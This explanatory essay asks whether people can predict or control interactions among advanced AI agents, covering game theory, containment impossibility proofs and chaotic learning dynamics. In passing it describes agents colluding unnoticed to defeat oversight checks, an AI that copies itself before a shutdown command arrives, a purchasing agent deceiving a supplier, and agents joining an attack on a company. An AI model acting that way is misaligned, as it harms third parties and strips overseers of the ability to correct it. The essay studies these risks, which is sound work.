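# Whether humans can understand or control what happens when advanced AI systems interact

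## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anybody meant them to work together. A team of coding agents inside one company is a multi-agent system, and so are the pricing agents of two rival petrol stations, even if they never exchange a message.

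Most research on AI safety has dealt with one system at a time and asked whether that system does what its users want. A smaller literature, which draws on game theory, economics and computer security, asks what happens between systems. One worry in it concerns capability. If AI systems become much more capable than people, people may lose the ability to follow what the systems do to one another, and with it the ability to step in when the systems fight or get in each other's way. As an argument, the worry has three premises:

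1. AI systems will come to exceed human understanding. People will no longer know how the systems work well enough to say what they are likely to do and why.
2. To predict how an interaction will go, one has to understand the systems that take part in it.
3. To control an interaction, that is, to steer, correct or stop it, one has to be able to predict it.

It follows that people will be able neither to predict nor to control what comes of interactions among advanced AI systems.

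The conclusion follows from the three premises, but a critic can deny any one of them and keep the other two. Better tools for inspecting AI systems, or other AI systems acting as interpreters, may explain the capable systems well enough for people to keep up. Prediction may not require understanding the participants. An economist can forecast that a cap on rents will lengthen the queue for flats without understanding any individual tenant. A fuse is a small counterexample to the idea that control requires prediction, because it protects a house from faults that nobody foresaw.

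How well the fuse works as a counterexample to the premise that control requires prediction depends on what "predict" means. The fuse's designer could not say which appliance would fail or when, but knew that too much current in a wire starts fires. The premise is false if predicting an interaction means foreseeing its course in detail. If it means knowing roughly which outcomes are dangerous and what comes before them, the premise is close to a truism, and people might well know that much about systems they understand poorly. The hard cases lie in between, where people know some of the dangerous outcomes but have never thought of the others.

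Refuting a premise does not prove the opposite conclusion, either. People may understand each agent well on its own and still be unable to predict how the agents will interact, and an overseer who correctly predicts a collapse may be too slow to prevent it.

### Strategy and equilibrium

Game theory offers a way to test the premise that predicting an interaction requires understanding its participants. A strategy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it may face. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that agents A and B work for different firms and send queries to the same online service. Each can hold back or flood the service with requests. The numbers stand for the useful work each agent gets done, A's first:

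| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A floods | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by flooding. If B floods, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by flooding. A does better by flooding in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both flood and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Both flooding is an equilibrium because an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both holding back is not an equilibrium, because either agent could go from 3 to 5 by flooding.

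An observer needs only the four pairs of numbers to make this forecast, along with the assumption that each agent picks whatever gives it the higher number. The observer does not need to know how A and B reason, and both could be far more capable than the observer. The owner of the service can also control the outcome by charging an agent more than 2 units for flooding. Holding back then becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does, because 5 minus the charge is less than 3, and 1 minus the charge is less than 0. The owner has to detect flooding and know roughly what it is worth to the agents, but does not have to read their code.

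The example doesn't show much, though, because real interactions seldom come with a table of payoffs, and many games have several equilibria. Two cars that meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and the payoffs don't determine which will happen. Predicting that requires knowing something about the drivers.

Even the prisoner's dilemma can turn out differently if the agents know enough about each other. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), describes work on programs that can read one another's source code. Two such programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither owner, having seen the other's program, would want to swap in a different one. (The ordinary, or Nash, equilibrium concerns an agent changing its strategy, not an owner replacing the agent.) Critch showed in 2019 that such programs can cooperate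 in a prisoner's dilemma by proving theorems about what the other will do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), discusses another route to cooperation: two agents that run on the same chatbot might each reason that the other will choose as it does, and so cooperate. The same payoff table can therefore lead to 1 each or 3 each, depending on facts about the agents that the table leaves out, and an outsider who cannot find out those facts cannot tell which outcome to expect.

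### Delegation to one system or to many

Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES as a survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They treat the relation between people and AI systems as one of delegation, and they name three abilities that people need in order to delegate well. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed; their examples are shutting a system down, repairing it and dismantling it. (This is narrower than "control" in the three-premise argument, which also takes in steering a system by instruction.)

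Under these definitions, people rely on control when they do not understand a system, so the definition of control cannot require full understanding. People may still lack control in practice. Critch and Krueger accept that switching off a malfunctioning machine works well for simple machines. It may fail for a system that runs something like food distribution, where no government could tolerate the shutdown, or for one that copies itself before the command arrives.

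They also sort cases by number, and count the humans first:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One principal | single/single: a person and her assistant | single/multi: a company and its fleet of coding agents |
| Several principals | multi/single: a committee that runs one system for a power grid | multi/multi: rival firms' trading agents on one exchange |

An institution can count as one principal if it is unified enough for an AI system to treat it as a single person. Interaction among AI systems belongs in the right-hand column, whose two cells pose different problems. A company with a fleet of agents can in principle read all their logs, set all their goals and switch them all off. No single firm can do that on an exchange, where the agents belong to many firms. Critch and Krueger ask how one party can understand a system that another party owns while respecting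 the owner's privacy. This is difficult even if the system is simple, so in the multi/multi case people can lack understanding even when no AI system is too complex for them.

Critch and Krueger expect other cases to develop into ones with many people and many systems. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will want to reproduce it. They call this the multiplicity thesis. It implies that progress on making a single system serve a single user can speed the release of many such systems before anyone has studied how they interact.

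Research on the multi/multi case is still limited in some areas. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of supervision, covers a single principal with one or more agents and sets aside agents that negotiate jointly. The technical architecture for supervision could accommodate several principals, but the analysis of who is responsible for what does not easily extend to them.

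### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together, as when two drivers who both want to avoid a crash follow different conventions about which side of the road to drive on.

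Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and end up worse off than they could have been. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every diner's assistant did the same, hardly anyone could get a table. The term also covers wars, lawsuits, and the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma where both players defect and get 1 each.

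Collusion is cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete or act independently. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. In a 2020 study cited by Hammond and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. This evidence is indirect because it consists of prices rather than an observed agreement, but Hammond and colleagues take it as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

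Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and modelling one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists seven risk factors that can lead to such failures: information asymmetries (agents know different things), network effects (a small change in connections alters the behaviour of the whole group), selection pressures (training and competition favour undesirable behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security (groups open new routes for attack). Several can occur together. In an earlier talk with the same title, Hammond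 (2023) sketched a conflict that begins with private information, escalates through feedback, and cannot end in a truce because neither side can credibly promise to keep it.

### Why the question is practical now

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the notice announcing the taxonomy, said most of these dynamics had yet to emerge. The scale of agent interactions has since grown. In September 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Two months earlier, hundreds of the company's agents had joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other.

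Li and Bye estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. They project this from expected shipments of memory chips, and slow construction of data centres could delay it. Ordinary businesses are well behind the laboratories. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 executives, and only about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

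Some writers already think that human oversight fails when AI agents interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this failure oversight saturation. Agents act faster than people can review, and the volume compounds with the number of agents. Reviewers come to trust outputs they no longer check, approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that exchanges among agents can also obscure critical information before any person sees an output. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency switches and rollbacks might not work either, and there may be nothing to roll back when agents take irreversible actions. These arguments rest on speed, volume and opaque processes, and don't require agents to be cleverer than people. If these writers are right, people could lose control of interacting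 agents even if the premise about human understanding never comes true.

Others hope that AI assistance or good rules can restore oversight. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods by which less capable systems might oversee more capable ones, such as giving the overseer more computing power or having capable systems debate each other, but cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems. ARCHES presents the hope for rules as an "optimistic view", in which people and institutions coordinate by ordinary political means. States did so when they agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger contrast that example with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge in the American stock market that grew out of competing firms' trading algorithms. They decline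 to say which precedent AI will follow, and argue for working on the multi/multi case before anyone needs the results.

Another view is that many systems are safer than one because they can keep one another in check. Critch and Krueger say this depends on unfinished research. If people can learn to detect and manage the relationships between powerful AI systems, a world with many of them could be safer. If those relationships prove too complex to arrange in a way that people can see is safe, that would be a reason to build at most one very powerful system, or none. Much also depends on whether the systems would stay independent. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for safe AI, including those in which some systems help oversee others, rely on the systems not cooperating. Agents that learned to collude unnoticed could make these checks ineffective even while they remained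 in place.

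## What people can foresee about a system more capable than they are

The claim that AI systems will come to exceed human understanding has a precursor in science fiction. Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that once minds greater than ours exist, we can no longer extrapolate from the present, and the world passes beyond our understanding. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, starts from his account but reaches a much weaker conclusion.

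The entry's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as it did by making that move. Its programmers could not play that well, so by building it they gave up the ability to foresee its moves. But they still knew it would steer towards winning positions and was very good at doing so. As a program gets stronger, people become more sure of how the game will end, even though they are less sure of its next move.

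A thought experiment in the same entry illustrates how an observer can know that Deep Blue's moves lead to wins without knowing what the moves will be. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the observer writes down a probability for every legal move. An imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves by lottery, using those probabilities. On any single turn, the observer expects the same thing from both players. Over a whole game, though, the observer would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move the observer gave 2%, the move is probably better than it looks, whereas if RandomBlue plays it, the lottery has probably picked a bad move. The two expectations can differ only because the observer can't calculate every line of play to its end.

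This kind of forecast is easier in chess than in most other settings, because everybody knows the goal and only the result matters. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that outside games, people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better", and that most ways of reaching any desirable state are unsafe or have bad side effects. A firm may correctly forecast that its AI purchasing agent will get parts cheaply without foreseeing that it will do so by deceiving a supplier.

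The rules of chess exclude most of what a clever opponent might otherwise do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015) observes that a novice can't imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. People have more reason for such confidence in noughts and crosses, because they already know the best play and no machine can surprise them with a better one. They have less reason for it with an agent that can run code and send messages.

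People can foresee some of what a more capable system will do even if they don't know its goal. An engineer who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it carries electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Very different goals call for some of the same means, such as energy, so people can expect a capable system to seek those means.

### Two strong engines

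In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time in Hamburg and won every game. He recalls that the score did not much surprise him. A spectator who knew nothing about chess except that Kasparov was far stronger could have forecast it. In 1997 he lost to Deep Blue by only 3.5 to 2.5, according to the chronology in *Chess and Informatics*. Knowing that both sides were brilliant and playing to win would not have helped a spectator forecast that result.

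The same thing happens when one strong engine plays another. Engine A is superb and wants to win, so A should win. Engine B is superb and wants to win, so B should win. At most one of these forecasts can come true, and which one depends on the difference in strength. The Elo rating system used in chess makes this explicit. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, A's expected score in a game is

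1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

An engine rated 400 Elo points above its opponent can expect to score 0.91 per game, and one rated 20 points above can expect 0.53. Adding 1,000 points to both engines' ratings changes neither figure, because the expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings. An observer who knows only that both engines are superhuman therefore cannot predict which will win.

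A weak player cannot spot a 20-point rating difference between two chess engines from their moves. Counting results requires no skill at chess, but if no games are drawn, it takes about 1,200 games to distinguish the stronger engine's lead from chance. Engines can play that many games, but two AI systems that fight over a contract or a computer network may do so only once, in versions that have never interacted before.

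The observer must also be able to tell who won. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses a related condition from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that people can reasonably follow an authority whose reasoning they do not understand on the strength of a good track record only if they can evaluate its performance themselves. Anyone can learn to recognise checkmate, but a principal may be unable to judge whether an agent has negotiated a good settlement for them.

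When systems have opposed goals, people can sometimes foresee the shape of an outcome without knowing the winner. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes a toy game in which two programs try to outguess each other, and a program's computing resources grow when it wins and shrink when it loses. Over a broad range of settings, one program got all the resources and kept them. An observer could have predicted this monopoly but not which program would hold it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly expected that economic rationality would make some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents predictable. The payoff table in the prisoner's dilemma allows this sort of forecast.

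When the systems' goals agree, forecasts based on those goals don't contradict each other. If two capable systems are both trying to keep a bridge up, people have two reasons to expect it to stay up, and they don't need to know which system is more capable. The systems could still fail to coordinate, for example if each leaves the repair to the other.

In many real cases, agents would share some goals and compete over others. Suppose the agents of two rival haulage companies both want the motorway open, and both want the same delivery contract. People can be fairly confident that the motorway will stay open, to the extent that the agents can affect it, but have little idea who will get the contract. They also can't be sure that competition for the contract won't disrupt the motorway. Each agent may also behave differently than it did on its own because, as Campedelli (2025) notes in *A Criminology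 of Machines*, agents learn from and adapt to one another in ways that people cannot always predict.

### Proofs that prediction is impossible

Yampolskiy offers a proof that people can't accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. A person who could predict those decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

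Yampolskiy's proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and he accepts that people may do better than chance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that people can't predict the moves "without machine aid". A novice with a second copy of a chess engine can often predict the engine's move by running the copy. But the copy needs as much computing power as the original, and the novice has to know what position the original will face, so this method is of limited use outside chess. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can forecast in detail except by running them step by step. They found that some of these processes become predictable when the description leaves out small-scale detail.

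Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, take a different route, through the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can take every possible program, together with its input, and always answer correctly which it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would amount to such a procedure:

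1. Suppose that a program called Harm exists. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes, and it answers correctly whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation and then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful part only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it does not.
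4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program's input. They define containment as stopping the machine when there is reason to predict that it will harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires deciding whether any given program will harm people. No general procedure can do that, so no general procedure for containment exists.

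The proof doesn't depend on intelligence and applies equally to spreadsheets and phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less concede this, noting that people run billions of programs without proof that none will set off a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that none will. But the researchers don't think the same confidence would obviously be justified for a superintelligence. They also accept that approximate methods might work, with an error rate that people could make as small as they like but never zero.

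CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that the theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, while engineers only need to know about the particular programs they build. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response also challenges the assumption that a superintelligence can run any program, since its makers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, but people choose what to work on for reasons. CSER claims only that the theorem doesn't make prediction impossible, not that AI systems will be easy to predict.

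An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now provides a good test of this reply. They illustrated the difficulty of containment with "busy beavers", the tiny programs that score highest among all programs of the same size. In one version, the busy beaver is the program that runs longest before it stops. Finding it requires knowing which programs of that size stop at all. For programs with five internal states, this was still an open question in 2021 because nobody had been able to determine whether about 40 of them stop.

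Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, enumerated 181,385,789 programs and determined whether each one halts. No universal method for deciding this can exist, so they wrote a collection of methods that each handle a large family of programs, and they proved the last 13 cases individually. Of the programs that halt, the longest-running stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 a specialist had predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

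That strongly supports CSER's distinction between all programs and the ones people care about, but it isn't wholly reassuring. One of the 13 stubborn programs behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop, so nobody could have learned that it never halts by running it and watching. Whether some six-state programs halt is still unknown, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that these cases are mathematically hard. CSER remarked that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle, which may well be true of programs that engineers write. But the stubborn five-state programs were found by exhaustive search, not written by anyone. Developers don't write the inner workings of modern AI models line by line either, but produce them by training, which is closer to a search than to ordinary engineering.

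It might therefore be better to build systems so that questions about them can be answered. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose assembling AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the whole always stops. Their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a filter that checks each output of a model and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless dummy output. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the standard by which the filter judges outputs.

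An agent calls its model in a loop, so it may never stop. A counter that halts the agent after a fixed number of steps solves that problem, but it doesn't help a filter that checks each output separately to judge the whole sequence. The difficulty grows with two agents, because a filter could pass every message from each of them and still miss the effect of the whole exchange.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such guarantees hold only while the system stays the same. He grants that people can in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. Having another AI system do the checking doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because a supervisor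 able to audit a fully general system would itself be fully general and need its own auditor.

This is again a theorem about all cases, and CSER's reply works here too. People could allow only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita thinks every such restriction sacrifices generality, fast checking or exactness. They disagree about whether a highly capable system must be free to run, or turn into, any program. CSER thinks it need not be, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. The impossibility proofs can't settle this, because that freedom is one of their assumptions. CSER's answer seems the more plausible for systems that people design with verification in mind, but it offers little reassurance about other systems.

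### Opacity, skill and volume

"AI will exceed human understanding" can mean that people don't know how a system works inside (opacity), that it finds good moves they would never have found (superior skill), or that it does more than they have time to examine (volume). Writers often conflate these, but each can occur without the others. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched and what it was searching for, but it still found moves they would not have found. A five-state program can be fully described in a few lines and has no skill at anything, but there are 181 million of them to examine. A neural network can be opaque and still do its job badly. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Arbital that a system less competent than people could still surprise them if it searches among possibilities that people handle poorly.

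Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside AI models, so it addresses the problem of opacity. According to Rost, its methods now work on models of commercial size, but they identify individual features and do not explain decisions. Better methods might reveal a system's goals, which people need to know to make any forecast that assumes the system will probably achieve them. They would help less with the problem of superior skill. A beginner who can see inside a chess engine that it rates a queen sacrifice highly still doesn't understand why the sacrifice works. Better methods could even worsen the problem of volume, because people would have internal records to read as well.

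AI assistance helps most when there is too much material for people to review. Whether it helps when the material is too difficult for them depends on whether they can check the assistant's answers more easily than they could find them. The busy beaver proof is the ideal case. Blanchard and colleagues wrote it for a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, so a reader who trusts the program doesn't have to follow every argument or trust the people who found them. If an assistant merely gives its opinion that two agents have reached a fair settlement, people have no such check and must trust an assistant whose reasoning they can't see. According to Rost, weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, but how far such help extends remains an open question.

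With both tools, people might learn the goals of two systems, and trial contests between copies of them could show which is stronger. People could still fail to predict the outcome, because some interactions are chaotic and some games have equilibria that are too hard to compute.

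## Why known agents can still interact in unpredictable ways

An observer who understands every agent in a group may still be unable to forecast what the agents will do together. This can be true even if each agent's program is only a few lines long and the observer has read all the code and knows each agent's goal and exactly how it changes its behaviour after every round.

One reason is that a game can have several equilibria. Suppose two firms' agents must exchange records in format O or format M. If both use O, the first agent gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both use M, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they choose different formats, the exchange fails and both get 0. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, as they were for the two cars on the narrow road. In a third equilibrium, each agent independently picks its preferred format with probability 3/5. The formats then match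 only 48% of the time, and each agent averages 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if both used the other agent's preferred format.

Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes. *α-Rank* (2019), which presents a method for ranking agents that play games, models it with two populations in which successful strategies spread. The populations spend equal time in the two matching outcomes and almost none in the mismatches. An observer of this model can be confident that the formats will match, but the two formats are equally likely. The firms could solve the problem by agreeing on a format in advance. Nobody has a general solution for larger games. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), there seems to be no way to choose among equilibria that is both principled and practical to compute.

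### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Even finding one equilibrium can be too hard. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, if players may randomise, but his proof doesn't provide a quick way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou later showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and further work extended this result to games with only two players.

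PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The task is to find the end of any line, given the start of one. An end must exist because the network is finite and a line can't run back into itself without giving some point two incoming arrows. But the searcher has only a short program that gives the points before and after any given point. With labels 100 binary digits long, the network can have about 10³⁰ points. Following a line at a billion points a second could take thousands of times the age of the universe.

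Finding an equilibrium is "PPAD-complete", which means it belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it. A fast method that worked for every game would also solve every line-following problem quickly. Most computer scientists doubt such a method exists, though nobody has ruled it out.

The result concerns the worst case. In many games the equilibrium is easy to calculate, including the prisoner's dilemma and every two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the hard games, an observer may be unable to calculate it. The agents may also be unable to find it, however capable they are, and so might not play it. Biggar and colleagues report that economists commonly reply that the players "will eventually get there". Whether that is right depends on what happens when agents learn from repeated play.

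### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, studied players who choose the best action given their forecasts and who learn only by watching each other. In their example, matching pennies, players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Each player can then correctly predict the other's probabilities, but not the other's next move.

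Foster and Young then change the prizes to an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins land, and neither player knows the other's tastes. Suppose A expects B to play tails and therefore plays tails too. If B is also a good forecaster, she predicts this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises.

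But a rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same to her. If past play leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127, her tastes would have to satisfy

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake)

to the last decimal place. After any given number of rounds, there are only finitely many histories and so only finitely many forecasts B could hold. If her tastes come at random from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. B therefore doesn't randomise, and neither does A.

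This argument assumes short-sighted players, but Foster and Young prove a version for players who plan ahead. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their actions. Each player's payoffs are then changed slightly at random, and only that player can see the changes. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. The forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", though not necessarily in every round.

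Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is using. Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. For example, if each player in matching pennies assumes that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias, each will respond by playing heads or tails for certain, so neither behaves as the other assumed.

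The theorem applies only to the players, and an outsider may be able to predict their behavior better than they can. Foster and Young point out that long-run frequencies can look regular to an observer even while the players keep misjudging each other. An outsider who knew both players' preferences and learning rules could calculate the short-sighted players' moves in advance. But people who act on their forecasts where the agents can see them become players themselves. For example, an auditor who tries to inspect whichever file an agent has altered, while the agent tries to alter whichever file the auditor will skip, is playing a form of matching pennies.

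### Chaos in learning

To calculate agents' moves in advance, the observer needs a rule for how they learn. The most studied one is the replicator equation. For two agents it is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx]

Here xᵢ is the probability that the first agent takes action i, and yⱼ is the probability that the second takes action j. A and B are their payoff tables. (Ay)ᵢ is the first agent's average payoff from action i against the second agent's current behaviour, and x·Ay is the first agent's current average payoff across all its actions. An action becomes more likely when its average payoff is higher than the agent's current average. *Coupled replicator equations for the dynamics of learning in multiagent systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2003) shows that the equation describes simple reinforcement learners with perfect memory when they adjust in very small steps.

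The equation makes it easy to forecast the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Let x be the probability that the first agent holds back and y the probability that the second does. Holding back earns the first agent 3y and flooding earns it 1 + 4y, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y). This is negative whenever x is between 0 and 1, and the same holds for the second agent. Each agent therefore drifts towards always flooding, unless it starts out never flooding.

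In rock-paper-scissors, the best action depends on what the other player is doing, so each player's adjustment changes what the other should do next. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that learning in a generalised version of the game can be chaotic. When the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, some starting points lead to simple paths and others to complex ones. When it is not zero-sum, play can go through temporary periods of chaos. Sato and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of chaos from learning in a basic two-person game, but they don't prove how common such chaos is.

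Chaos has a standard measure. Start two copies of a system a tiny distance d₀ apart, and call the distance between them after time t d(t). The Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average rate at which the gap grows:

λ = lim (1/t) ln(d(t)/d₀)

where d₀ shrinks towards zero before t grows without limit. If λ is positive, a small error grows roughly as d₀e^(λt) until it is as large as the range of possible behaviour. In a system whose behaviour stays within bounds, a positive λ is the usual sign of chaos.

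An invented example shows how quickly this ruins a forecast. In each round, a large population of agents chooses between two servers, A and B. Agents copy others who use A, but less so when A is crowded. If a share x of the agents uses A in one round, the share in the next is exactly 4x(1 − x), a rule mathematicians call the logistic map. An observer knows the rule exactly but measures the starting share as 0.300001 when it is actually 0.300000.

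| Round | True share on A | Forecast share on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

By round 20, the observer expects server A to be almost empty, but 94% of the agents are on it. For this rule, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per round, so the error doubles each round on average. An error d₀ takes about ln(D/d₀)/λ rounds to reach a size D. For D = 0.1, this is roughly 17 rounds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

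The observer can still predict that, over a long run from almost any starting point, the share on A will exceed 90% in about one round in five. If the server fails above that level, people know that it will fail often and can add capacity, but they can't say well in advance which rounds it will fail in.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied how common chaotic behaviour is. They generated games with random payoffs and had the players adjust their strategies using a standard learning model, in which each player favours actions that would have done well in the past and gradually forgets old rounds. They varied how fast the players forget and how strongly their interests conflict.

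When players forget quickly, play usually settles at a single resting point, regardless of where it starts. When they have long memories and competing interests, play tends to be chaotic or to run in cycles. In one chaotic game with three players and 20 actions each, the probability of a given action varied by as much as a factor of 10²⁰. When players have long memories and common interests, play settles at one of many resting points, depending on where it starts.

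Play is less likely to settle at a single resting point when there are more players. For p players with competing interests, the range of settings in which play fails to settle grows roughly as √(e(p − 1)) when p is large, where e is about 2.718, so going from 101 players to 401 roughly doubles it. When two players have exactly opposed interests, any amount of forgetting stabilises play, but with three or more players a small amount is not always enough.

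The formula comes from a calculation for games with an unlimited number of actions. Simulating such games takes so much computer memory that Sanders and colleagues could check the formula only against small cases, down to four actions each for five players, where the fit was rougher. They also counted a run as chaotic if it hadn't settled or begun to repeat after 500,000 steps, though they acknowledge that some runs look chaotic for a very long time and then suddenly settle. Someone watching a live system would have the same trouble telling these runs from truly chaotic ones.

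### Questions about learning that no procedure can answer

When a system is chaotic, small measurement errors make its long-run behavior unpredictable. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) shows that in some games, some questions about long-run behavior can't be answered even when the starting point is known exactly.

Andrade and colleagues use the replicator equation with a single payoff table and start both players with the same strategy, so their strategies stay identical. They construct a table for which the learning process can imitate any computer program. The program and its input determine the players' starting strategy, and the players' strategies later enter a certain region if and only if the program stops with a particular output. A general method for deciding whether learning ever reaches a given region would therefore solve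 the halting problem, so no such method exists. Whether play will reach an equilibrium is a question of the same form, and Andrade and colleagues conclude that no general method can answer it either.

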